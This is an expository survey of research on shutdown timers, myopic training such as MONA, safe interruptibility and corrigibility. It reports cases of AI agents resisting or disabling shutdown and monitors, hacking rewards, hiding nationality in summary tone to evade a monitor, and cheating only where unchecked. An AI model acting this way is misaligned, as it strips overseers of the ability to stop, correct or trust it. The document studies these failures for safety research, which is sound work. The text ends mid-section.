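A deadline limits how much an agent can gain by resisting shutdown, which makes elaborate plans pointless. If gaining control of the company's servers takes a day, an agent that runs for ten minutes has no reason to begin. But quick resistance can still benefit the agent, and a more capable agent may need less time to resist.

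### Doubt about the clock

If an agent's objective ends at the deadline and there is no penalty for running over, the agent may carry on when it is unsure of the time. It loses nothing by continuing if the deadline has passed, and earns a reward if it hasn't. The timer's penalty gives the agent a reason to stop when it is unsure. In the example, another second of work is worth at most 1 point, so the agent should stop once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 60,000 chance that the deadline has passed. If its clock might be five seconds slow, it can stop five seconds early and lose at most 5 points.

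If an agent's objective refers to the real time, the agent would gain nothing by setting its clock back. But if the program that calculates the reward reads a clock that the agent can alter, setting that clock back would avoid the penalty, so the designer has to prevent the agent from altering it.

Doubt about whether shutdown will work is harder to deal with, because the proof assumes that shutdown can be made certain. Suppose the most reliable policy available still fails with probability ε. By the same comparison, the chance of overrunning is then at most 1/C + ε. With C at 100 and ε at 0.1%, that limit is 1.1%, compared with 1% when shutdown can be made certain.

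The larger problem is that the agent might act to reduce the remaining risk. A 0.1% chance of a 60,000-point penalty lowers its expected score by 60 points, so it would give up as much as a tenth of the task's maximum reward to eliminate that chance. It might build a second program to switch it off if the shutdown fails, which would leave that program running after the deadline. Raising C makes this worse. With C at 10,000, the same 0.1% chance lowers the expected score by 6,000 points, ten times the task's maximum reward, and the agent might abandon its work to make its shutdown more reliable. The designer should therefore keep 1/C well above the failure rate of the shutdown mechanism, which limits how strong a guarantee the timer can give.

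### Successors and trading partners

An agent with a timer can also start other programs. If the invoice agent launches a helper to match invoices faster, it gains nothing from the helper's work after the deadline. But it has no reason to give the helper a deadline, and doing so takes time. The agent could therefore leave behind a long-lived successor simply because it is indifferent to what happens after its own deadline.

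The designer can define shutdown to include stopping every program the agent has started, directly or through other programs. The agent then incurs the penalty if it leaves a helper running. The definition has to cover copies on other machines and work handed to outside services, because the agent may exploit any gap that makes the task easier. A broader definition also makes shutdown harder to guarantee, which brings back the problem of ε.

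Trade can give the agent a reason to serve others' long-term goals, even if it has none of its own. Suppose a supplier's agent plans a year ahead. It offers to settle fifty disputed invoices within the next ten minutes if the invoice agent raises the supplier's credit limit for the coming year. The invoice agent's reward depends on the fifty invoices and not on the credit limit, so it accepts. The timer doesn't prevent this. A similar problem arises if the agent's task is to imitate people, because people also act on long-term goals.

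In both cases, the task reward encourages actions with lasting effects. The timer avoids adding an incentive to survive past the deadline, but it can't correct a task reward that favours harmful actions before then. The designer has to handle those actions by restricting the agent's permissions or penalizing particular long-term effects.

### Goals that differ from the reward

The proof describes an optimal policy for the timer's reward, but training may produce a different policy. An agent that has always trained on ten-minute runs might learn to stop after ten minutes. It might instead learn to stop when its list of invoices is empty, if the list always ran out by then. Both goals fit the training, but an agent with the second goal would keep going past ten minutes if the list never ran out. This is the problem Krakovna and Kramar describe, applied to the timer.

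*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose final goal is to shut down. The agent finds it useful to take steps towards shutdown, but if it confuses the usefulness of those steps with reward, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them.

Thorstad's objection to the counting argument supports using a timer. If agents carry over what they learn to new situations, training them on many tasks and deadlines should make them stop on time more reliably in those situations too. That is a reason to vary the training, but it gives no guarantee like the one for optimal agents. The lengths of the training runs also don't determine how far ahead the agent plans.

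### Why a timer is not a button

If the score for being shut down is badly chosen, an agent with a shutdown button has a reason to prevent or cause a press. A timer avoids this problem because the agent can't change when the deadline arrives. The designer can therefore set a very large penalty for running late without giving the agent a reason to manipulate anyone into pressing a button.

An agent with only a timer might not shut down when someone presses a button, because its reward is set in advance and doesn't depend on what the operator later wants. Suppose the manager notices at two in the morning that the invoice agent is paying the wrong supplier, and the deadline is at six. The agent can still earn 240 minutes of reward, so if resisting takes two minutes, it gains by resisting whenever the chance of being stopped is above 0.8%. Once the manager announces that she is about to stop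 it, that chance is close to 100%, and resisting remains worthwhile until 5:58.

Shorter runs would reduce the damage. With a ten-minute timer, the manager would wait at most ten minutes for the agent to stop, provided nobody restarted it, but the agent could do only work that fits into ten minutes. Longer runs allow more ambitious work but also give the agent more opportunity to do harm. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the usefulness of power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a chance of acquiring near-absolute power. Its argument uses decisions with a finite number of steps, so a final step does not in itself remove the incentive to seek power. A timer has to be much shorter than the time the agent would need to acquire that power, which the designer may not know.

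## Does training on short horizons produce agents that plan only briefly?

A shutdown timer removes an agent's reason to outlast the deadline only if the agent's goal also ends at the deadline, and training on short runs doesn't guarantee such a goal. A short run and a short planning horizon are separate limits, and an agent trained on brief episodes (training runs after which the environment resets) may have neither. An agent trained on ten-minute jobs may still learn a goal that extends much further into the future. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, notes that researchers use such terms loosely.

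### A planner that looks N steps ahead

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. At each step, the agent

1. uses what it has learned about its surroundings to build a model of the next N steps,
2. finds the policy with the highest expected reward in that model, which ends at step N, and
3. takes the first action of that policy in the real world, then starts again.

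Holtman claims two main benefits for this design. First, the agent never invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps, so people trying to foresee bad outcomes have less to look for. Second, if the reward function puts the wrong value on events that can happen only in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

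A short horizon can also make an agent less productive. Suppose the invoice agent matches one invoice a minute, but could spend 20 minutes building a table of supplier names and then match 1.25 a minute. Over the next N minutes, building the table yields 1.25(N − 20) invoices instead of N, which is more only if N is above 100. An agent that always looks only 60 minutes ahead never builds the table, even if it runs for a year. Over that year, it matches about 20% fewer invoices than it could have.

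With a moving window, the gain from resisting shutdown doesn't shrink over time as it does when a timer nears its deadline, so an agent that looks ten minutes ahead has as much reason to resist after a year as it had at the start. To remove the incentive, the designer has to make the horizon no longer than the quickest way of resisting would take. Holtman gives another of his designs a separate cut-off after a fixed number of steps, in case the people overseeing it become incapacitated.

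Holtman's first claim is about plans, but an agent can also gain power without planning to. If each new permission saves the invoice agent a few minutes within the hour, it will keep acquiring permissions, and after a year it may have more than anyone meant to grant.

In Holtman's design, the programmer sets the planning horizon N directly. A language model learns whatever planning it does, so a designer who wants it to have a short horizon can only control what the training rewards.

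### How MONA works

In myopic training, outcomes beyond a short window never reinforce an action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this at Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

MONA is a response to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Some reward hacks take a single step, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates it highly. MONA addresses the others, which need at least two steps that work only in combination.

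Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximize the return, which includes the discounted rewards for all later steps. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgement. For an action aᵢ taken in state sᵢ, the training maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. For a language model, the training works as follows:

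1. The agent attempts the whole task.
2. The overseer scores each step by how useful it looks, without seeing what it led to.
3. The training program cuts the record into single steps.
4. The program updates the agent on each step's own score, so no reward from a later step flows back to an earlier one.

Suppose an agent writes a checklist for judging its work and then does the work. A thorough checklist earns a reward of 0.9, but the work then scores only 0.6 against it. A lax checklist earns 0.7, and the work scores 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning (without discounting) optimises the total reward, so it favours the lax checklist, by 1.7 to 1.5. MONA optimises the first step using only that step's reward, so it favours the thorough checklist, by 0.9 to 0.7.

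A MONA agent can still carry out long plans. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and yet write coherent paragraphs. The aim is for the agent to learn only those long plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to manipulate the approval it is about to receive.

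### What happened in the test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model.

In the coding task, the agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used the sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.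 To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they believe affected the learning in subtle ways.

The agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

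The agent with ordinary training beat that limit without alerting the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality on the application, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

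In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then score twice. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, while MONA taught it to push in one box and finish. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent stopped doing so, which shows that MONA can remove a learned hack as well as prevent one in this environment.

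A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but then went back to competing, as agents trained with MONA did.

### What MONA costs in ability

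A MONA agent earns less reward than one with ordinary training, almost by definition. More importantly, it won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce such a move.

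"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" also proves that MONA finds an optimal policy, and so loses no performance, if the approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect. If the approval instead reflects what a particular expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on how well the overseer can judge a step in advance.

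The experiments don't measure how much performance MONA loses on tasks with sound rewards, where ordinary training might have an advantage. All three environments had faulty rewards by design, so the extra reward from ordinary training was worthless or harmful. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems and would first try better monitoring.

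A designer can also compromise by having the agent learn from actual rewards for the next M steps and from approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. But when the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera, and found that the more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned to block it. As with a timer, the safe length therefore depends on how long the harm takes, which the designer may not know.

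### Approval based on results

MONA works only if the overseer judges whether a step looks sensible and ignores how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test what happens when approval depends on the outcome instead. They gave each summary to a separate, frozen model, which decided on the loan, and used the score for its decision as the approval. Although the training was still myopic, the hack soon returned, and the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality.

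This is awkward because results are often the easiest feedback to get. An alternative is to train a program to predict what a good overseer would approve of. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this with two classifiers, one estimating the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and used the difference between the estimates as the approval. Heath also checked the original comparison against the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, but this check did not repeat their neural-network training.

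| Training in Camera Dropbox | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

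### Why there is no guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues say they can't prove that MONA prevents multi-step hacks, because an agent may take the first step of a hack that happens to look good in its own right, and then be able to complete it. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, since long hacks that look good but do harm are hard to find by accident.

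A longer planning horizon does not always lead to more reward. In a three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it chooses the path that is better over two steps but worse over all three. An agent's horizon is therefore only a rough guide to how capable or dangerous it will be.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Dividing the work into smaller steps makes such hacks easier to spot, but MONA offers no protection if one step is big enough to do serious damage.

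MONA changes only what reinforcement learning encourages. An agent may already have picked up a tendency to hack from another source, such as its pretraining text.

### From short training to short-term goals

*Non-myopia stories*, a forum post that collects reasons why an AI might become far-sighted, calls a model myopic if it cares only about the current training episode. Training on short episodes does not guarantee myopia. Nothing that happens after an episode affects the reward, so long-term goals are not rewarded, but they are not automatically penalized either. As with the timer, more than one goal can fit the same training. An invoice agent trained on ten-minute jobs may learn to match these invoices or to keep the company's books in order for years. Training distinguishes between the two goals only when the long-term goal reduces the agent's reward within the ten minutes.

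MONA's use of overseer approval makes it even harder to tell whether an agent has a long-term goal or only seeks approval. If the overseer approves steps that will help the company next year, an agent whose goal is to help the company next year may score as well as one whose only goal is approval.

A horizon learned in steps may also span a different length of time in deployment than in training. An agent trained on 50-step episodes might take a step every second in training but wait a week between steps in deployment while suppliers reply, so that 50 steps take almost a year.

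In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Evan Hubinger and a co-author distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, which is short-sightedness in the agent's own reasoning. They say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not enough to ensure it. They also argue that even an agent that cares only about the present may act as if it cared about the future.

Their example is a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should always press it. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for reward later, which is also what an agent does if it hides its real goals during training in order to pursue them afterwards. Hubinger and his co-author describe four reasons why a myopic agent might still refrain:

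- **It reasons that its predecessor is like itself.** If it presses, the agent in the previous episode probably pressed too, leaving it with a loss of 10. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained. Refraining then seems better by 9 points, although the agent's choice can't affect the past.
- **It doesn't know which episode it is in.** Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose by pressing.
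- **It suspects that it is a simulation.** An earlier version of the agent may be predicting its behaviour to decide whether it should exist. The agent may then defer to the earlier version's wishes to improve its chances of existing.
- **It has a different short-term goal.** An agent whose only goal at each moment is not to press the button is perfectly myopic, and never presses it.

The first three reasons depend on the agent thinking about its own situation in unusual ways. Hubinger and his co-author suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that rules out such reasoning. They doubt that the fourth will matter much in practice, because the troublesome goals seem more complicated than the ones training would ordinarily produce.

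In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, Anders and Alex think that reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking agents that care about reward only within the episode, and that these are the most likely result. But a model may already care about the rewards of every copy of itself when reinforcement learning starts, and continue to do so if training pushes only weakly against it. They also consider it moderately likely that a model would behave well in training to protect its long-term goals from change. These are judgements, and they are difficult to test because a model that protects its goals in this way would look myopic in training.

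### The demand for longer horizons

Even if myopic training reliably produced short-sighted agents, developers might not want them. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks myopia might well help, because a short-sighted agent has weaker incentives to deceive people or gather resources for later use. But people will want to automate work with long-term aims, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments. Short-sighted systems could do parts of this work, and even draft long-term plans for people to carry out, but Carlsmith expects competition to push people towards automating all of it. He also expects training on tasks with many sequential steps to produce far-sighted agents by default.

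Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* (2023) is more optimistic about using AIs for safety research. Much of this research consists of fairly short tasks, such as finding bugs in code or running brief experiments, and people can judge the long-term effects themselves. Some of the necessary research may be both long-term and beyond human ability, but Carlsmith questions whether an AI would have to pursue long-term goals of the dangerous kind to do it.

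*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that simple myopic training could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would make them unsuitable for many uses. Google DeepMind sees human approval as a possible remedy, because people can often recognize a good step that they would not have thought of. A very powerful agent could still exploit the approval, but would have much less scope for gaming its reward. Google DeepMind leaves open whether the method can compete with ordinary training. It is more pessimistic about designs that make an agent optimize less strongly in general, for example by accepting the first action that is good enough, because it expects them to reduce performance too much.

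Other researchers are deliberately lengthening the horizon. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for extremely long tasks whose reinforcement learning uses progressively longer time limits. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on the shortest examples gave up too early, and those trained on the longest went on too long. On one text-editing task, an agent trained on medium-length examples succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while one trained on examples twice as long succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many steps. These results concern how long agents persist at a task, not whether they have long-term goals.

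*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) treats short-sightedness as a fault to correct. In its simulation, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. The model starts a new conversation each morning, with only its notes and the business records carried over from earlier days. If it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. The model can prevent this by paying for emergency supplies.

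In a business simulation, only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. Short deliveries drove customers away in 323 simulated quarters. The models linked the falling orders to their own short deliveries in 69 of these, and in only 12 did they both write this down and protect all their customers within three days. Models could often describe a delayed consequence without acting on it, so a model's ability to explain long-term effects is poor evidence of how far ahead it acts.

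Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the results. They restarted old simulations from points between day 60 and day 85, let the model continue to the end of the quarter, and rewarded it only if its final profit beat the original run's. A decision could therefore earn credit for its effects up to 30 days later, which MONA would not allow.

In a business the model had not seen before, the training reduced how often the model withdrew protection from customers, from 5.8 times per quarter to 1.0. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 3 in 12 to 1 in 12. Average profit rose by an estimated $1,489, but the gain is uncertain (standard error $1,133), and the business still lost money.

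A MONA overseer who knew the trade could have taught the same lesson by approving when the agent protected every customer from the first day, without waiting to see the quarter's profit. Bansal and colleagues wrote a simple program that does this, based on wholesalers' usual practices, and it earned more than any of the models. Rewarding the final result would be more useful where no overseer knows the right practice, but it would also be harder there to tell a new insight from a new way of cheating.

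## Can a learning agent be interrupted without learning to avoid it?

An agent that learns from delayed results can also learn from being stopped. If a stop lowers the agent's reward, reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to the stop less likely, even if the operator did not object to them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for ways to prevent this.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort, even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

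Newspapers described Orseau and Armstrong's solution as Google's "big red button". El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this description misleading because the difficulty is in training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid a kill switch, which is itself easy to install.

### Overriding the agent's actions

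Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Their model has three parts:

- **The trigger, I**, gives the probability that an interruption should start, given the history so far. It might be 1 when the operator sends a signal or the robot nears a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- **The interruption policy, π^INT**, chooses the agent's actions during the interruption. It might make the robot stand still.
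- **The probability of interruption, θ_t**, is the chance that the agent obeys the trigger at step t.

The interruption operator combines these with the agent's own policy π. After history h, the agent takes action a with probability

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h).

If the operator sends the signal and θ_t is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy otherwise.

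To test for safe interruptibility, suppose the interruptions stop at step t, after many have occurred. We then compare the expected return from following π with that of the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, some sequence of θ_t that rises to 1 makes the gap between these returns shrink to zero as t grows. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

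### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new figure.

| Algorithm | Update after action a in state s earns r and leads to state s′ |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over all actions a′ |
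| Sarsa | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next |

In a simpler version of the warehouse, sorting earns a reward of 0.6 and ends the job. Walking to the door earns nothing, but from there the robot can carry in a box for a reward of 1 or turn back for 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Half the time, the operator interrupts the robot at the door and makes it turn back.

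Both algorithms learn that carrying is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0. They differ on the value of walking to the door:

- Q-learning: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Sarsa: 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.45

Q-learning estimates the value of being at the door from the best action available there, even if the operator forces the robot to do something else. Walking to the door therefore has a higher estimated value than sorting, so the robot keeps going there. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes, including the forced ones, so the robot stays inside.

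Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change to Sarsa, drawing a′ from the agent's own policy even when the operator has forced a different action. The robot's own choice at the door is to carry a box, so the value of walking there rises back to 0.9, apart from the effect of occasional exploration. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in a finite world where the agent can reach any state from any other, provided it explores enough.

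### When the stop ends the reward

Now suppose the operator switches the robot off just after it has chosen to carry a box, instead of overriding its choice. Half the time, carrying then earns 1, and otherwise it earns nothing, so its value falls to 0.5 and the value of walking to the door to 0.45. Q-learning gives these figures too, because the stop is now part of the task. This is why Orseau and Armstrong override actions and leave the task unchanged.

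The mistake is easy to make in practice. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated moon lander with emergency stops. In one test, they set the penalty for a stop to zero, so training should have left the lander's original policy unchanged. But they also treated each stop as the end of the episode when computing the learning updates. Because a stop then cut off all later reward, the lander learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. Their remedy is to end the run but still count the estimated value of the next state, as if the run had continued.

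*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to carry on working and earning reward. This presumably works only as long as the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world.

### How often the agent must ignore the button

If an interruption always forces the same action in some state, the agent never tries the alternatives there and can't learn what they are worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore the trigger some of the time. In one of their schedules, an agent that has visited a state n times explores there with probability c/√n and obeys the trigger with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the agent obeys 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000.

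On the nth visit to a state, the chance that the agent ignores the trigger and also explores is cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often, but the sum grows very slowly. Suppose a state has four actions and the operator always presses the button there. On average, the agent will have tried an action that neither it nor the interruption policy favours once after about 31 visits, and ten times only after about 10^17. If the operator presses the button half the time, the agent reaches an average of ten tries in fewer than 2,000 visits.

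An emergency button that fails one time in ten is not much use. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start but slows learning further. A designer would probably make the agent always obey, and accept that it learns little about the states where people usually stop it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether obedience can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. It has a list of all deterministic computable environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience, and sometimes explores with a burst of random actions. With slightly more exploration, this agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, meaning that its average gap from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. The probability that it obeys an interruption rises as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which is only 93%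 after a million steps. They offer the agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small test. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way, it must pass a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it until the episode ends. It can disable the stops by taking a longer path over a button.

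Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns on-policy (from the value of the policy it is following), learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning that learns off-policy, did not. But they first had to change Rainbow to learn from the action that actually happened rather than the one it had proposed. Otherwise, the algorithm would have attributed the robot's failure to move to the proposed action.

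The same indifference did harm in another test from the same paper. The agent could drink whisky for 5 points, but 90% of its actions would then be random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the next state as if it could still follow its best policy. A version of Rainbow that used the Sarsa update avoided it.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show exceptions to the pattern these results suggest, that off-policy agents ignore interruptions and on-policy agents don't. They tested two on-policy versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, while Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does.

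| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | No |

Some runs of Virtual Sarsa wavered late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. The quantity an algorithm optimizes, and in particular whether it includes the effect of the override, predicts how the algorithm behaves.

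In another of their tests, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and can cheat at either. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborts the task if the policy would cheat there. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to cheat, and the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there, where nobody checked. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality, which avoided the abort and earned the most reward. All 100 training runs gave the same results. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that kept failing are preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

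### Several agents at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. In an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, even though he still has full control of his own car. Bob's car can therefore learn to tailgate.

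With several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace Orseau and Armstrong's definition with one about the learning process. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that every agent still explores enough despite interruptions, and that interruptions do not affect any single update, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action.

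Q-learning agents meet this standard if they observe every agent's actions, but not if they see only their own. Suppose two agents earn a point when they choose the same option, 0 or 1. The second agent prefers option 1 and chooses 0 only 5% of the time, when it explores. If an operator keeps forcing it to choose 1, and it obeys 90% of the time, it will choose 0 only 0.5% of the time. The first agent then finds option 0 less rewarding, but can't tell why because it doesn't see the second agent's actions.

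The remedy is to tell every agent when an operator has interrupted any of them, and to exclude those steps from learning. This works because, in this model, the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the action turned out. If operators interrupted only when a car reached a certain junction, the car would learn from the remaining steps that it can't get there.

### What an agent loses by ignoring interruptions

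Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct. If it isn't, the operator's decision to step in is evidence of the error, but a safely interruptible agent doesn't learn from it. If the manager stops the invoice agent for paying the wrong supplier, the agent will pay the same supplier the next night unless she also corrects its reward.

Some robotics researchers therefore train robots to avoid interventions, but this can also go wrong. Pronovost and colleagues stopped their lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. A method that rewarded it only for avoiding stops taught it to stay away from the ground, while a method that also kept it close to its original policy taught it to land.

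An agent that expects no interruptions also won't prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people stop at 2 a.m. every day. It shouldn't resist, but it should put down what it is carrying before it is stopped. They suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

### Language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether interrupting a language model during reinforcement learning teaches it to avoid interruptions. The closest work has other aims. In *MInTRL* (2026), a second model overrides a few of the tokens that a language model writes during training, to improve its answers. *ShutdownMod* (2026) sends shutdown requests to agents that have already been trained.

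The theory gives little guidance for language models, because developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes one attempt, for drones. The method excludes interrupted steps from the policy's reward-based update, but still estimates each state's value from what happened after the override. Earlier actions can therefore receive less credit because they led to an interruption, as they do in Sarsa.

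### An agent that already understands the button

Safe interruptibility limits what an agent learns from interruptions, so it doesn't restrain an agent that can predict them before anyone has pressed the button, as a language model might from its training text. Suppose the warehouse robot can jam the button for a penalty of 0.1, and its model of the world includes the operator switching it off at the door. It calculates that walking to the door is worth 0.45, sorting 0.6, and jamming the button before walking to the door 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it jams the button on its first day.

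Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent also plans ahead, but they define the override as part of the agent, so the environments the agent considers don't contain the override. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) points out that their approach requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signal. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats its subject as only one subproblem of corrigibility.

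Hudson proposes a reward for agents that know about the button. The designer gives the agent a way to refuse a stop without penalty, then rewards each action with the return it would bring if the agent refused. Accepting a stop earns a small bonus. For the warehouse robot, walking to the door earns 0.9 whether or not it would refuse a stop, and jamming the button first earns 0.8, so the best choice is to walk to the door and accept the stop. The method requires an agent that cares only about the reward for its current action, and this kind of myopia is hard to guarantee through training. The method also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking stops when doing so doesn't lower its reward. Other researchers try to make agents indifferent to how long they run.

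Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When instructed only to pass the tests and informed that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the new goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, but still cheated in 92% of attempts. Hudson expects that training on the goal would make the behaviour more robust, but leaves this to later experiments.

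## Can an agent be made not to care how long it runs?

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run, which would remove their motive for resisting shutdown even if they already understand their shutdown buttons. A shutdown timer removes that motive only at the deadline, whereas Thornley's method has to work at every moment of a run.

### From preference to resistance

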